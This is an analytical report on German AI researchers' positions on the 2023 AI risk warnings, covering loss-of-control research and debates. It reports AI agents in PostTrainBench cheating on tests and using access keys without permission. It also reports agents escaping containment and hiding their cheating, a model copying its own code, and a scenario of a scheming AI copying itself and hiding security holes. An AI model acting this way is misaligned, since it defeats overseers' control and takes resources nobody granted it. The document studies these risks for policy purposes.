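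Silja Vöneky, a professor of law in Freiburg, said in the Universität Freiburg's *Kein Hochrisiko-Bereich ist so wenig geregelt wie KI* (2026) that AI could do catastrophic or existential damage in two ways. Agents could escape human control, or criminals and states could use AI models for cyberattacks and for developing biological weapons more quickly and easily.

Vöneky's interviewer mentioned the suspicion that talk of extinction is calculated publicity. She replied that eminent scientists had been raising the possibility of uncontrolled self-improvement for more than ten years, at first as a very small or unclear probability, and that they were not opponents of scientific or economic progress. She finds their arguments entirely convincing. Her reply fairly defends the scientists' motives, but it does not cover company heads with products to sell, and sincere people can still be wrong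 about the danger.

### Which reasons support which warning

The table sorts the reasons given by the four people who explained their views in some detail. It omits Hutter because the descriptions of his interviews do not establish his own reasons. Four people are too few to show how common any reason is among researchers in Germany. As far as the evidence here shows, only Hoos signed either of the two warnings.

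| Reason | Who gave it | Does it support a six-month pause? | Does it support a global priority on extinction risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Hamprecht, Hagendorff, Vöneky | Yes, if the time goes into making systems controllable | Yes, if the loss could be permanent and deadly |
| Misuse | Hamprecht, Vöneky | Weakly | Yes for biological weapons, no for faked videos |
| Concentration of power | Hoos | Weakly | No |
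| Lack of regulation | Hoos, Hamprecht, Hagendorff, Vöneky | Yes | Only if the rules address extreme risks |
| Public research | Hoos, Hamprecht, Hagendorff | No | Only if the research is about safety |

Lack of regulation is the most direct reason for a pause, since a pause would give lawmakers time to act. That reason also applies to people who care only about present harms. But six months is a short time for legislation. Hoos expected the EU to finish the AI Act by the end of 2023, and a pause that began when the letter came out would have ended in September, so companies might have resumed training before the law was ready.

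Concern about concentration of power is only a modest argument for a pause. A pause would let others catch up with GPT-4, but nobody can build a 10-billion-euro research centre in six months. The concern does not support the extinction statement at all, because a world in which two American companies control AI may be unfair but still safe from extinction. Altman and Hassabis both signed the statement (Goudarzi, 2023), and signing it did not commit them to anything that would have weakened their companies' position.

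People who agree that misuse is a reason for concern can still draw opposite conclusions about what to do. A pause in training would not take existing models away from criminals, though it would delay more capable ones. Hamprecht considers faked videos, personalised fraud and propaganda, and notes that developers also build AI tools to detect fakes. Since attackers will not stop, he wants defenders to continue. This approach works best where defence can keep pace with attack. His argument is weaker for Vöneky's example of biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people before any defence was ready. The risk of such an attack could also justify signing the extinction statement, even for someone who doesn't believe that a machine would ever resist its owners.

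Hamprecht's version of the loss-of-control argument supports the extinction statement most clearly, because in it the system is capable of killing everyone. Hagendorff's version, a chain of small incidents, fits less well. It is a reason to test systems for longer and limit their access, and most of that work concerns models already in use, which the pause letter would not have affected. But he also stressed that safety tests take time and can't keep up with development, which is a reason to slow down whether or not the chain ends in extinction.

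Those who called for public research wanted two different things. Hoos wanted Europe to build competitive AI of its own, which someone with no fear of AI could also want. Hamprecht wanted his university to work on alignment. Hagendorff complained that Germany has no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense, and that almost nobody there is training the people needed to test models independently of the companies that make them.

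## Research papers and expert reports

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an October 2023 paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, describes step by step how people might lose control of AI. Of the nine Germany-based AI scientists who signed the extinction statement, only Frank Hutter is among the paper's 25 authors. Other research on the subject comes from people in Tübingen, Bochum and Bonn who are not among the statement's Germany-based signatories.

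Writing a paper or advising a government takes far more work than signing a statement, but it isn't always a sign of greater fear of catastrophe, because much of what researchers call AI safety deals with ordinary errors and attacks.

### From fast progress to loss of control

The journal *Science* published the paper in May 2024, coinciding with an international AI summit in Seoul, according to the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024). Hutter lists the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the University of Freiburg as his employers, and no other author lists a German institution. He was therefore still endorsing the warning a year after he signed the extinction statement. The authors call it a consensus paper, so he may not have written or agreed with every sentence, but it commits him to much more than the statement did.

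Bengio, Hinton and colleagues begin their argument with the speed of AI development. Each year, spending on training the most advanced models was tripling, computing chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. Technology companies also had enough cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, which would sustain a yearly tripling for about four to six years. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. They don't predict when AI will outperform people in many critical areas, but they want governments to take seriously that it could happen in this decade or the next.

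Such a system could have goals that nobody intended. The reward that developers use in training imperfectly reflects what they want, and the training data never covers every situation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A criminal could also give a system a harmful goal on purpose.

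The paper then discusses whether people could stop the system. Computer worms have evaded removal for decades, and AI is getting better at hacking, manipulation and planning. An AI system might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself to servers around the world, or hide security holes in the software it helps to write. The paper also describes a route without scheming, in which competing companies, governments and armies might hand decisions to AI and cut back on expensive human checks because those who keep the checks fall behind. It warns that both routes could lead to an irreversible loss of control and, at worst, human extinction.

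The competition route needs fewer assumptions and resembles the gradual process Hagendorff described in 2026. But the paper does less to explain why people could never take those decisions back, or why the result would be deadly. The scheming route explains both, but it assumes an AI with harmful goals and the skill to outwit everyone who tries to stop it. The paper reports no original experiments and gives no probability for either outcome.

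The paper makes more specific demands. It estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety, and calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Publication shares don't measure spending, but the gap is wide enough for the comparison to make sense. Part of the money would fund work on bias and on systems that fail in unfamiliar situations, so a researcher who thinks extinction far-fetched could support much of the programme.

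Under this plan, governments would write rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows. They would protect whistleblowers, monitor supercomputer use, and give outside auditors access to the inner workings of models from the start of development. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable, as aircraft makers do. Governments would also be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and halt their development.

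The pause letter had asked for an immediate halt, whatever the next models could do, while the plan in Science called for a halt only if worrying abilities appeared. A sceptic who expects slow progress could accept that plan, since they would also expect the strictest rules never to apply. By May 2024, Hutter had endorsed giving governments the power to order a halt.

### Safety research in Tübingen

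The word "safety" covers work on reliability and work on loss of control, which rest on different assumptions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. A chatbot that invents a court ruling is unreliable, and a lawyer who relies on it may lose a case, but this is not a loss of control. The 2025 edition gives two conditions for loss of control, the ability to undermine human control and the use of that ability, and the 2026 edition adds a third, a setting that gives the system the opportunity. Research on robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unusual inputs or deliberate attacks, can be worthwhile even if these three conditions are never met together.

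Jonas Geiping's group in Tübingen works mostly on robustness and security. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen run it jointly, and it started in October 2023, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Research Overview*. Its full name, Safety- and Efficiency-Aligned Learning, promises models that are safe and also economical to run. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives four examples of its safety questions:

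- data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data
- watermarks that identify machine-made text or images
- privacy when several parties train a model together without pooling their data
- inputs designed to make a language model misbehave

A bank or a hospital would want answers to all of these questions. The group also asks whether anyone can ever make such models "safe" and how to define the word, which could also cover larger dangers. Geiping's own opinion of those dangers, which he discussed with journalists in August 2026, can't be inferred from his choice of topics.

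Maksym Andriushchenko's group is closer to the concerns of the 2023 warnings. He finished his doctorate in Lausanne in 2024 and had moved to Tübingen by early 2026. The Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen* announced his group under the name AI Safety and Alignment. He has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety, the publisher of the extinction statement, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment*. The profile *Maksym Andriushchenko* at MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, lists among his interests the risks of automating AI research and the obstacles to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. These interests suggest that he considers loss of control possible, though a researcher can also study a danger to find out whether it is real.

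### AI agents that train other models

Andriushchenko worked with colleagues in Tübingen and at the company Thoughtful Lab to test how much of AI researchers' work AI agents can already do. Their paper, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026), examines post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. If agents could do this well on their own, AI might improve faster, and fewer people would see what the new models had learned. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that automated AI research could bring loss-of-control scenarios closer.

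Each agent received a small raw model, a test on which to improve the model's score, one powerful graphics processor and ten hours. The agent had internet access but got no starter code or training data. The researchers paired each of four raw models with each of seven tests, in subjects from school arithmetic to medical advice, making 28 tasks. They prohibited agents from training on the test questions or submitting a different model. A separate language model checked for cheating, and any run it flagged received only the raw model's score.

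In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to train a Google model to write short programs. It found a data set online and wrote a filter to remove any test questions. The first training attempt ran out of time, so Claude cut the data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000 and started again. After a little over nine hours, the Google model solved 37 per cent of the problems, up from none in a first trial on 20 of them. The agent's use of its own language model cost $4.62.

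| What the researchers scored | Weighted average over seven tests |
|---|---|
| Raw models | 7.5% |
| Raw models shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The makers' own finished models | 51.1% |

The best agent tripled the raw models' score but reached less than half the finished models' score. The second row makes this result less impressive. Raw models often fail because they don't answer in the required format, and giving them a few worked examples, without training, produced two thirds of the best agent's gain.

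The agents sometimes beat the professionals on narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's models to score 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own finished version scored 67. But Google had built a general assistant, whereas the agent only had to improve the model's score on this test. The 89 per cent was also unusually good, since the same agent averaged 31 per cent on that test across the four models, and its scores varied greatly between runs.

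Some agents broke the rules by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of making one. Others came across access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. *PostTrainBench* calls this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a later study of the same behaviour, points out that several rules in the agents' instructions are so specific that Rank and colleagues may have added them after earlier agents cheated.

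The unauthorised use of keys bears most directly on loss of control, because the agent took a resource that nobody had given it. By Stix and colleagues' definitions, it would be at most a deviation, with little harm and an easy remedy. It also doesn't establish that the agent had a goal of its own. An agent that only pursues a high score, without distinguishing between permitted and forbidden means, would behave the same way. The absence of such a goal would reassure the owner of the keys less as agents of this kind became more capable.

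*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* offers a standard for judging such results. It examines 19 earlier studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and reward hacking. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last point. The evidence on reward hacking came from only two studies and was rated "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. Better evidence may be impossible to get for the most dangerous abilities, since no responsible researcher would let a system escape to prove that it could.

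*PostTrainBench* is too recent to be among the 19. It is more realistic than many laboratory tests, because the agents worked for hours with ordinary tools on the open internet and nobody had told them to pursue a goal at all costs. The best score rose from 9.9 per cent for a model released in September 2025 to 23.2 per cent in the paper of March 2026. By November 2026, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) had described how to train agents for this kind of work, citing *PostTrainBench*. A test that safety researchers build to track a risk also gives others a target to train agents towards.

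### Safeguards that fail together

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and Florian Mai of the University of Bonn considered methods for preventing catastrophic harm from highly capable AI. No single method is reliable enough, so AI companies plan to combine several and hope that if one fails, another will work.

Their arithmetic shows how much depends on that hope. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail only once in ten billion cases, provided the failures are independent. If the safeguards always fail in the same situations, the combined risk is still one in ten, and nine of them are useless. Even a 1 per cent chance of an event that disables all ten makes the overall risk at least 1 per cent. An eleventh safeguard can bring it below that only if it still works when the event occurs.

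Dung and Mai examined seven alignment methods against seven conditions under which they might fail. The methods range from training on human ratings to Bengio's proposal for an AI that explains the world but doesn't act in it. One condition is that safety makes a system slower or less capable, which may lead developers to leave it out, whichever method they had planned to use. Another is a sudden jump in ability beyond what the method's designers had prepared for.

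Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the methods they compared share many weaknesses, though by no means all. If that is right, the danger is greater than the number of safeguards suggests, and money should go to methods that fail in unusual ways, even if they fail more often. But the analysis is theoretical. It identifies conditions in which several methods could fail, and nobody has measured how often they would. It also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and regulation, which may well have different weaknesses.

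### What researchers in Bielefeld disagreed about

A workshop at Bielefeld University's Center for Interdisciplinary Research brought together computer scientists, philosophers, neuroscientists, mathematicians and social scientists to find out why they judge AI risks so differently. In *The AI Risk and Safety Landscape*, the organisers, Koch, Paaßen and Herbert, report disagreement about which risks are likely and which safety methods are promising. No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so there is no record from which to estimate the risk of one.

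The participants also couldn't assume that they agreed about what AI can do today. Koch and colleagues suggest that this depends on which mistake each researcher fears. Some worry that people overestimate AI and that employers will replace staff with systems that can't do the job, while others worry that people underestimate it and will miss abilities until they cause harm. The two groups look for different evidence and see different risks as urgent, which would explain why more information about AI systems doesn't automatically lead them to agree.

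The participants also disagreed about alignment. Some researchers try to define a zone of safe operation mathematically and prove that a system will never leave it. Others at the workshop objected that there may always be a situation the definition doesn't cover, for example after a hack.

They did agree that most risks depend on how people use the technology as well as on the technology itself, and that consciousness has little to do with how dangerous an AI system is. The organisers also saw signs of agreement that further massive scaling of AI models was inadvisable, at least until convincing safety methods exist. They suggest smaller models for specific purposes instead. This position goes further than the six-month halt in the pause letter, and people who worry about discrimination could support it as readily as people who worry about extinction. But the organisers took no vote, and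 their summary doesn't show how many participants would have endorsed this conclusion.

### Krüger and the International AI Safety Report

Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, is Germany's nominee to the expert advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, the main international assessment of AI safety, according to the British government's list, *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*. The panel comments on drafts but does not endorse any policy. Two researchers from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen had other roles in the latest edition, published in February 2026, though none of the 2023 signatures came from Tübingen. Andriushchenko oversaw the sections on what AI can do now and may do by 2030, and Bernhard Schölkopf, the institute's scientific director, was a senior adviser, as he had been in 2025, according to the institute's *ELLIS Institute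 PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report includes a disclaimer that warns against attributing its contents to any one adviser or author.

When the first edition came out, Krüger said he saw the greatest danger in faulty AI systems. DFKI's press release *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI that doesn't work in people's interest could gradually influence society as it becomes part of daily life. It lists the faults: systems invent facts, don't understand causes, miss context and reproduce biases from mainly English training data. It mentions loss of control in one sentence, as a controversial point.

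Krüger didn't claim that loss of control was impossible, and he could rank it low without contradicting the report, which recorded experts' disagreement about it. The 2026 edition also shows that the evidence for faulty systems differs from the evidence for loss of control. Lawyers have cited court rulings that a chatbot invented, and in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions. The evidence for loss of control came mainly from laboratories, such as a test in which a model copied what it had identified as its own code to another server. Someone who ranks dangers by documented harm will put faulty systems first, but someone who ranks them by expected harm may not, because even a small chance of everyone dying counts heavily.

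He recommended neurosymbolic systems, which combine learning from data with formally recorded knowledge about the world, and wanted Germany to invest in safety technology and not rely on regulation alone. These recommendations fit the problems he identified, but they also fit the work of his institute, DFKI, on certification, explainable systems and human oversight. A research director is likely to notice problems his staff can solve, though he may equally have directed them to the problems he considered most serious.

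Krüger's "greatest danger", that AI gradually influences society without anyone deciding that it should, is also close to passive loss of control. The 2026 edition treats passive loss of control separately from machines that actively resist their operators.

In February 2026, DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026) quoted Krüger's call for a German AI safety institute that would track the risks and continuously advise the federal government. He said there was no "airbag for AI" yet, meaning a reliable mechanism that protects people before major damage occurs, and again called for investment in research. DFKI's summary covers unreliable agents, misuse and the effects on human autonomy, but it omits the International AI Safety Report's separate section on loss of control. That section reported early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, at levels too low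 for people to lose control.

Schölkopf also serves in an advisory role on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members the UN chose from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Scientific Director Bernhard Schölkopf Joins UN Global AI Panel*. When the panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, its co-chair, Bengio, said in a press release that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported. Bengio was speaking for himself, so his statement doesn't show what Schölkopf thinks.

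By September, the evidence went beyond laboratory findings. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. These incidents are hard to classify as either reliability problems or loss of control. Krüger would call an agent that breaks out of a test to improve its score a faulty system, but it is also beyond its operators' control for as long as nobody notices.

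## Recorded debates: how colleagues answered

On 1 December 2023 Holger Hoos, a signatory of both warnings, told German journalists that he wanted a ban on research aimed at AGI, and that AGI was still a long way off. He was speaking at an online briefing where two other AI researchers and an ethicist answered the same questions. OpenAI had just dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, and journalists wanted to know whether a rumoured OpenAI algorithm called Q* was a step towards AGI. The transcript is Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023).

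Kristian Kersting, who leads the machine learning group at TU Darmstadt, agreed with Hoos that nobody should build AGI but didn't expect anyone to manage it in the foreseeable future. Jessica Heesen, an ethicist in Tübingen, thought much of the debate was science fiction and marketing. Marcus Liwicki, a machine learning researcher at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, thought language models merely reproduced their training data. Elsewhere, other colleagues objected to the pause letter, though a person can reject a pause without doubting the danger, and vice versa.

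### Hoos's proposed ban

In comments to the Humboldt Foundation, Hoos had defended the pause letter as a chance to write better rules, but banning a whole research goal goes much further than a six-month delay. His reason for a ban was that society wasn't ready to handle AGI responsibly, however near it was.

Elon Musk had talked of a robot that could do every human job in his factories, and Hoos asked how many people would still work there. He said AGI would make inequality far more extreme, and that even if everyone could live comfortably without a job, many would lose the sense of purpose that work gives them. He also saw no technical reason for progress to stop at the human level. Beyond that level, he would worry a great deal about loss of control, because an intelligent system can get around the safeguards its makers build in.

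Most of Hoos's case for a ban doesn't depend on loss of control. An AGI that obeyed its owners perfectly could still make everyone else's work worthless, so arguing that loss of control is implausible isn't enough to answer him.

The moderator asked Hoos how he could want to ban research on something so unlikely. Hoos compared AGI to an asteroid impact, which people shouldn't wait to take seriously until they discover an asteroid that will hit the Earth in three years. His two views are compatible because people may need to start preparing long before they expect AGI to arrive. For example, someone might expect AGI in about thirty years but see a one in ten chance that it will arrive within ten, and think countries would need ten years to agree on a ban and enforce it. That person could call AGI distant and still want negotiations to begin now. Hoos also allowed for another sudden jump, which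 few people would rule out after ChatGPT.

Kersting had brought up cloning earlier in the briefing. Germany forbids human cloning, and he saw no difference between copying a person biologically and copying one in silicon, though he wanted to know what lawyers thought. The German prohibition concerns embryos, so it doesn't cover software. Hoos used the comparison to explain how a ban could work in practice. He said a scientist who wanted to clone people would get no public funding in Germany, no post at a public institution and probably no job at a biotechnology company.

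AGI would be harder to ban than cloning a person, which is a recognisable act. AGI could emerge from a series of ordinary product improvements, and a company could delete the term from its plans without changing its research. Kersting warned that people might reject something under one name and then build it under another. Hoos also didn't explain how a ban would apply to the American companies he was most worried about. Governments could base a ban on computing power, the proxy the Future of Life Institute suggested for the pause, but such a ban would also stop projects with other aims.

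The 2025 statement on superintelligence makes a similar demand. The Decoder quotes Stuart Russell, who signed it, saying it isn't a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Hoos's ban was also conditional, since he spoke of limits that people shouldn't cross at present. But his condition was that society be ready, and a technical proof of safety wouldn't satisfy it.

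Hoos held to this view in August 2025. According to Science Media Center Germany's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), he said that whether AGI was desirable mattered more than whether it was possible. If it became available the day after tomorrow, he said, it would be a catastrophe for society and the economy, to put it mildly.

### Doubts about the danger

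Kersting based his doubts on how much the AI systems of 2023 couldn't do. He said that ChatGPT had just turned one and still couldn't blow out its birthday candle, while an AGI would have to grip objects, play the cello and understand social norms, all in one system. He also argued that no machine could solve every task, because some true statements have no proof and many questions have no single right answer.

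The argument from logic rules out an all-knowing machine, but not AGI as Hoos defined it, which only has to match people, who can't prove unprovable statements either. A journalist asked whether an AI might lack manual skill and still surpass people intellectually. Kersting replied that there were different degrees of AGI and no agreed definition, which left the possibility open. That is the important possibility for loss of control, because a system can break into a computer network without manual skill.

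Heesen objected partly to the people who were raising the alarm. In her view, OpenAI used the word "alignment" to take over a debate that researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency had been having for years. She said the company had imagined a malicious superintelligence and supplied the tools to tame it, which she called a brilliant marketing gimmick. She also distrusted appeals to "human values", since right-wing populists have values too. Hoos agreed, and saw no sign that OpenAI was trying to take a broad range of values into account.

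A company can profit from a real danger, as makers of smoke alarms do. OpenAI's interests are a good reason to check its claims, but they don't explain why Hoos, who criticised the company as sharply as Heesen did, also worried about loss of control. The technical problem also remains even if people disagree about values, because a system that nobody can direct won't reliably serve anyone's values.

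Heesen also criticized a story in which people ask an AI to find a remedy for lung cancer and it kills everyone, because without people there would be no lung cancer. She called the scenario totally unrealistic and said it was a complete mystery to her how that was supposed to work. The story is indeed a weak prediction, since it skips every step between the instruction and the deaths. Its defenders use it to illustrate the more modest point that a system can satisfy the wording of a goal in a way its users would never accept. Heesen asked why a superintelligence should be malicious, but the argument, including Hamprecht's version, doesn't require malice.

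She did accept a milder version of the danger. Later in the briefing she said that AI systems have a certain autonomy and can get out of control, for example through feedback loops, and that developers must set limits. She regarded this as a matter of product safety, like the strict controls on surgical robots. Her disagreement with Hoos was therefore mainly about scale, because Hoos feared systems clever enough to stop a regulator from withdrawing them as it could a faulty surgical robot.

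Liwicki said that OpenAI's work was more engineering than research, though the engineering was excellent. He argued that its models were statistical and simply reproduced what they had been trained on. A model trained on many mathematics exams would eventually be able to do mathematics, but he did not consider that intelligence. He also thought a superhuman AI would need so much energy that it was far from achievable. He said a ChatGPT query already used ten times as much energy as a Google search.

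This description was already becoming dated in 2023. In a 2024 essay in the Heidelberg magazine Ruperto Carola, Hamprecht accepts the metaphor of a "stochastic parrot" for earlier language models but says that language models have since become more capable. Thilo Hagendorff gave a more specific counterexample at the 2025 briefing. His group trained a model on wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France, and then asked the model about itself. It described its own behaviour as deceptive, although none of the training examples contained such a description. This result is hard to explain as simple reproduction, though one experiment doesn't establish that a model understands itself.

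Liwicki himself gave a reason for concern when he described three stages of alignment: people correct an AI's answers, AI helps people make better decisions, and AI takes over alignment research. Once people are no longer involved, he said, AI might develop in a direction that no longer reflects human values. He considered the third stage rather utopian, but the agents in *PostTrainBench* have since done part of such work on their own.

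In July, AIhub (2023), a website about AI research, published a discussion among six researchers, including Oskar von Stryk, a roboticist at TU Darmstadt. The host asked whether any of them was really worried about an existential threat. "I think the existential threat to humans is the human," von Stryk answered. He said that technology does nothing by itself, so the solution is to educate people and make them willing to act responsibly. He admitted that this might be too naive.

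People can be responsible for an AI system and still lose control of it. If a company carelessly releases an AI agent and then can't stop it, people caused the problem, but teaching them responsibility afterwards won't end it. Von Stryk's solution also requires most or all people to behave well, although a single careless developer is enough to create a dangerous system.

His second argument resembled Liwicki's. He said that machines could learn but not understand, and that people overestimated ChatGPT because its answers sounded plausible, but a deeper question would produce a stupid one. This was a fair observation about the systems of 2023, but it is a reason for calm only as long as AI systems keep failing on deeper questions. Nobody in the discussion argued the signatories' side at length, though Sanmay Das of George Mason University came closest. He didn't put AI on the same scale as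 nuclear war, but said that warnings from people he greatly respected made him question himself.

All of these objections leave open the possibility that machines will one day become more capable than people. Ralf Otte, professor of automation technology and AI at the Ulm University of Applied Sciences, rejected that possibility in a 2025 opinion piece for Physik Journal. He argues that computers work by mathematics and human brains do not. Learning changes the physical structure of a brain, but in a computer it changes only the contents of registers, where a processor stores numbers. He concludes that the limits of mathematics, including Gödel's incompleteness theorem, are the limits of AI. In his view, machines may beat people at individual tasks but will never surpass the whole person or develop themselves further.

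Each step of Otte's argument is open to question. Changing the contents of a register is a physical change too, because the numbers exist as electrical states. Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but not that people can recognise all of those truths. People also make mistakes that a consistent system wouldn't. The dispute is about whether the brain follows rules that a computer could imitate. Hoos called this a philosophical question in 2025, but thought there was much to suggest that behaviour as complex as ours could arise from a relatively simple basis.

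Even if Otte is right about the whole person, a narrower machine could be dangerous. It might surpass people at hacking and persuasion yet be unable to fetch coffee, which Otte doesn't expect a household robot to do even in fifty years. Otte himself thinks AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and he expects governments and companies to use it for surveillance. He says that Geoffrey Hinton is right to warn about AI, but he rejects one of Hinton's main reasons for the warning.

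### The yardsticks of 2023

A journalist at the December 2023 briefing asked how anyone would recognise AGI. Hoos suggested self-driving cars and the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The speakers also pointed to mathematics and logical reasoning. Three years later, most of these criteria no longer give reason to think that AGI is far away.

| Yardstick | The speakers' view in December 2023 | Late 2026 |
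|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Models could pass exams like those in their training data | Met and exceeded |
| Logical reasoning | Very weak in ChatGPT | Met at a high level, though not with complete reliability |
| Turing test | Not passed | Met in short conversations |
| Self-driving cars | Nowhere near | Met in some cities, but not everywhere |

The change is greatest in mathematics. The Tübingen researcher Jonas Geiping said in August 2026 that in two years models had gone from being unable to do mathematics to understanding it at university level, according to Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). That was an understatement by the end of the year, when AI systems had solved famous problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. Liwicki's 2023 explanation can't account for this, since a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. He had also said that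 solving real cryptographic problems would be a different matter, but AI has since produced new results in cryptography.

A proof is a chain of logical steps, so these results also bear on logical reasoning. As late as August 2025, Hoos saw no way for larger or gradually improved language models to ever reason as rigorously as specialised AI systems, such as those that check computer chip designs. The newer systems have shown that he underestimated the technology. He can fairly reply that many of them work with software that checks each step, which is close to the combination of methods he found missing in 2023. He also set a standard above human ability, because a chip design has to be correct every time.

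Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a Turing test in 2025 in which participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then decided which was human. They chose GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular kind of person, as the human 73 per cent of the time. That meets the test in its usual form. Hoos had asked for a convincing pass that didn't depend on a superficial definition, and a long conversation with an expert questioner would be a harder test. But he had also said that a convincing pass would be the time to start thinking seriously about AGI.

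Hoos considered driving a demanding test because it requires constant interaction with the world. He noted that the trials in San Francisco were going badly and that companies were starting to fail. Since then, the American company Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars in several cities. Its cars only operate in areas it has prepared for, whereas the 17-year-old in Hoos's comparison can learn to drive almost anywhere. Otte's prediction that self-driving cars will never work worldwide therefore remains untested.

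Kersting had already said that chess seemed to be a test of intelligence until machines mastered it, and that people were now treating mathematics the same way. He could therefore accept every success in the table and still deny that AGI is close. In August 2026 he repeated his example of baking a pizza, pointing out that a model can explain the recipe but has no oven.

Hagendorff had warned a year earlier against basing such arguments on what AI can't do yet, because it may be able to do it two years later. Progress on the yardsticks weakens the 2023 objections that relied on what AI couldn't do at the time, and strengthens Hoos's case for preparing early. It doesn't prove that AGI will arrive or that people would lose control of it.

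### The distraction objection and the case against a pause

Some colleagues objected to the warnings without first settling whether the danger was real. On a technical mailing list in March 2023, Georg Rehm of DFKI responded to news of the pause letter by calling it "nothing but hype". He referred readers to the linguist Emily Bender, who had urged policymakers not to fall for the distraction. In June, at Science Media Center Germany's briefing *Regulierung von KI* ("Regulation of AI"), the legal scholar Matthias Kettemann called talk of wiping out humanity scaremongering and objected to putting hypothetical risks ahead of smaller dangers that already exist.

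In December, Kersting argued directly to Hoos that warnings of catastrophic AI risk were a distraction. He said people don't discuss asteroid impacts as if they were as important as climate change, but the open letters had given AGI that status. He feared that some people were using AGI as a smokescreen, and he preferred to work on current problems. He also found it odd that Musk had called for a six-month pause and then, six months later, had his own AI system.

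Hoos accepted most of this. He said there were far more urgent problems than AGI and named the 2024 elections, in which campaigns could use generative AI to manipulate about two billion eligible voters. But he was glad that NASA employs people to think about asteroids, and he wanted some AI researchers to think about the risks of AGI in the same way, without their work dominating public debate. After this exchange, the two men disagreed mainly about whether the open letters had already distorted priorities.

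Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the extinction statement, had answered the objection on the day the statement appeared. NPR (2023) quotes him as saying that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice is not "either/or" but "yes/and". He is right that the concerns are compatible, but that doesn't guarantee that both get attention, because parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited money.

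Some evidence suggests that the public can distinguish immediate AI risks from a future threat to humanity. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) reports that most people clearly separate concrete problems from abstract scenarios, and worry more about the immediate risks. Koch and colleagues, who organised the Bielefeld workshop, cite media studies in which economic risks such as job losses take up most of the public discussion, leaving less room for harms to marginalised groups. If so, extinction isn't the only subject that crowds out others, and may not be the main one. Neither finding shows how researchers divide their time or how governments divide their budgets, which is where a distraction would do the most damage.

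Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who spoke alongside von Stryk in the AIhub discussion, noted that donors worried about existential threats were funding the organisations behind both texts. He also repeated critics' suspicion that large companies wanted regulations that would keep out competitors. But he thought Hinton, Bengio and many others were genuinely concerned and that the other groups might be exploiting them. This is a more careful version of Heesen's marketing argument because it separates how a campaign began from whether the people who joined it were sincere.

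Urs Gasser, who holds a chair in public policy and technology at the Technical University of Munich, made the most detailed German case against the pause. In TUM's interview *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help*, published on 3 April 2023, he agreed with the letter's central worry that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful systems to be always reliable, helpful, honest and harmless. But he argued that a pause would not help solve this problem, because nobody could enforce it worldwide and six months was too short to introduce the rules the letter wanted. He said developers should instead improve the technology step by step and adjust the safeguards as they went.

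Gasser also thought that the letter drew attention to the wrong things. It warned of AGI when products already on the market needed a closer look, and it focused on successors to GPT-4 when existing systems were already spreading misinformation and bias. It also overlooked available tools, such as the more than 400 aids for putting the OECD's AI principles into practice and a 70-page guide from the American standards institute NIST on finding and managing bias.

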